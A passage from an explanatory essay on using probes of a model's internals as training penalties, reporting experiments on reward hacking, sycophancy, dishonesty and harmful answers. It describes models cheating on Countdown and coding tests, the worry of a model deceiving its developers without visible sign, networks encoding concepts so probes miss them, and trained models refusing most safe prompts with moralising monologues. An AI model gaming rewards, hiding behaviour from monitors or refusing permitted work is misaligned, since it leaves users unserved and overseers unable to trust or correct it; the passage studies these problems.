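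These numbers make the reply look stronger than it is, partly because of the text used to test the probes. In the Countdown and harmlessness tests, the trained model processed text it hadn't written, namely attempts by the original model and answers from a public dataset. A good score shows that the model still recognises cheating or harm in someone else's text, but not that a probe would catch the trained model's own remaining misbehaviour. The sycophancy test was easier still, because it used template replies such as "I stand corrected" and "I disagree", which anyone could tell apart from the words alone.

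A new probe also needs new labels. Fel and colleagues got theirs by checking whether the model had opened a file, or by using a dataset in which people had already marked the harmful answers. The critics worry most about a model that deceives its developers without leaving any sign in its output, and nobody would know which of that model's examples to label. For honesty, there may not have been a good detector even before training. On the prompts that Libon and colleagues used to measure honesty, a linear probe scored only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards.

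The experiments also put little pressure on the models to hide anything. In Countdown, honest play could get as much reward as cheating, and in the harmlessness experiments, nothing rewarded harmful answers. Nanda expects internal penalties to work best in these conditions, because gradient descent tends to find the easiest solution and a penalty only has to make the unwanted behaviour harder to learn than the alternative. By contrast, the small networks that developed a code that linear probes could not detect needed the penalised concept for their task. No one has run the same probe tests on a large language model that can do its task well only by misbehaving.

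A model can become less useful even if the detector still works after training. Fel and colleagues trained Mistral for 400 updates and Llama for 1,000 with the frozen-model reward. The original probe still scored 0.85 and 0.86, and measured harmfulness stayed at 0.01. But the models answered harmful prompts with moralising monologues or strings of refusals that ran to the length limit, and they answered only 40% and 58% of safe prompts. Training couldn't change how the frozen copy processed a text, so it shifted the policy towards texts that the copy scored well. Long runs with the probe loss also produced unusable output, in this case repeated fragments and single letters. Fel and colleagues conclude that training still needs a limit on length or on how far the model may move from the original.

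How well a reward penalty works also depends on the detector. *hacktrace* (2026) compares several detectors as penalties for a model that writes code. After longer training, the paper's own detector reduced cheating to 0.0%, while a different probe fitted to the same labels left it at 50.9%. At half the penalty strength, however, the paper's detector did worse than that probe. A third detector, based on word frequencies, stopped working during training, and cheating rose back to 46% of the solutions that passed the tests. The paper's own detector, which had not been used in that run, flagged 96% of the cheating solutions.
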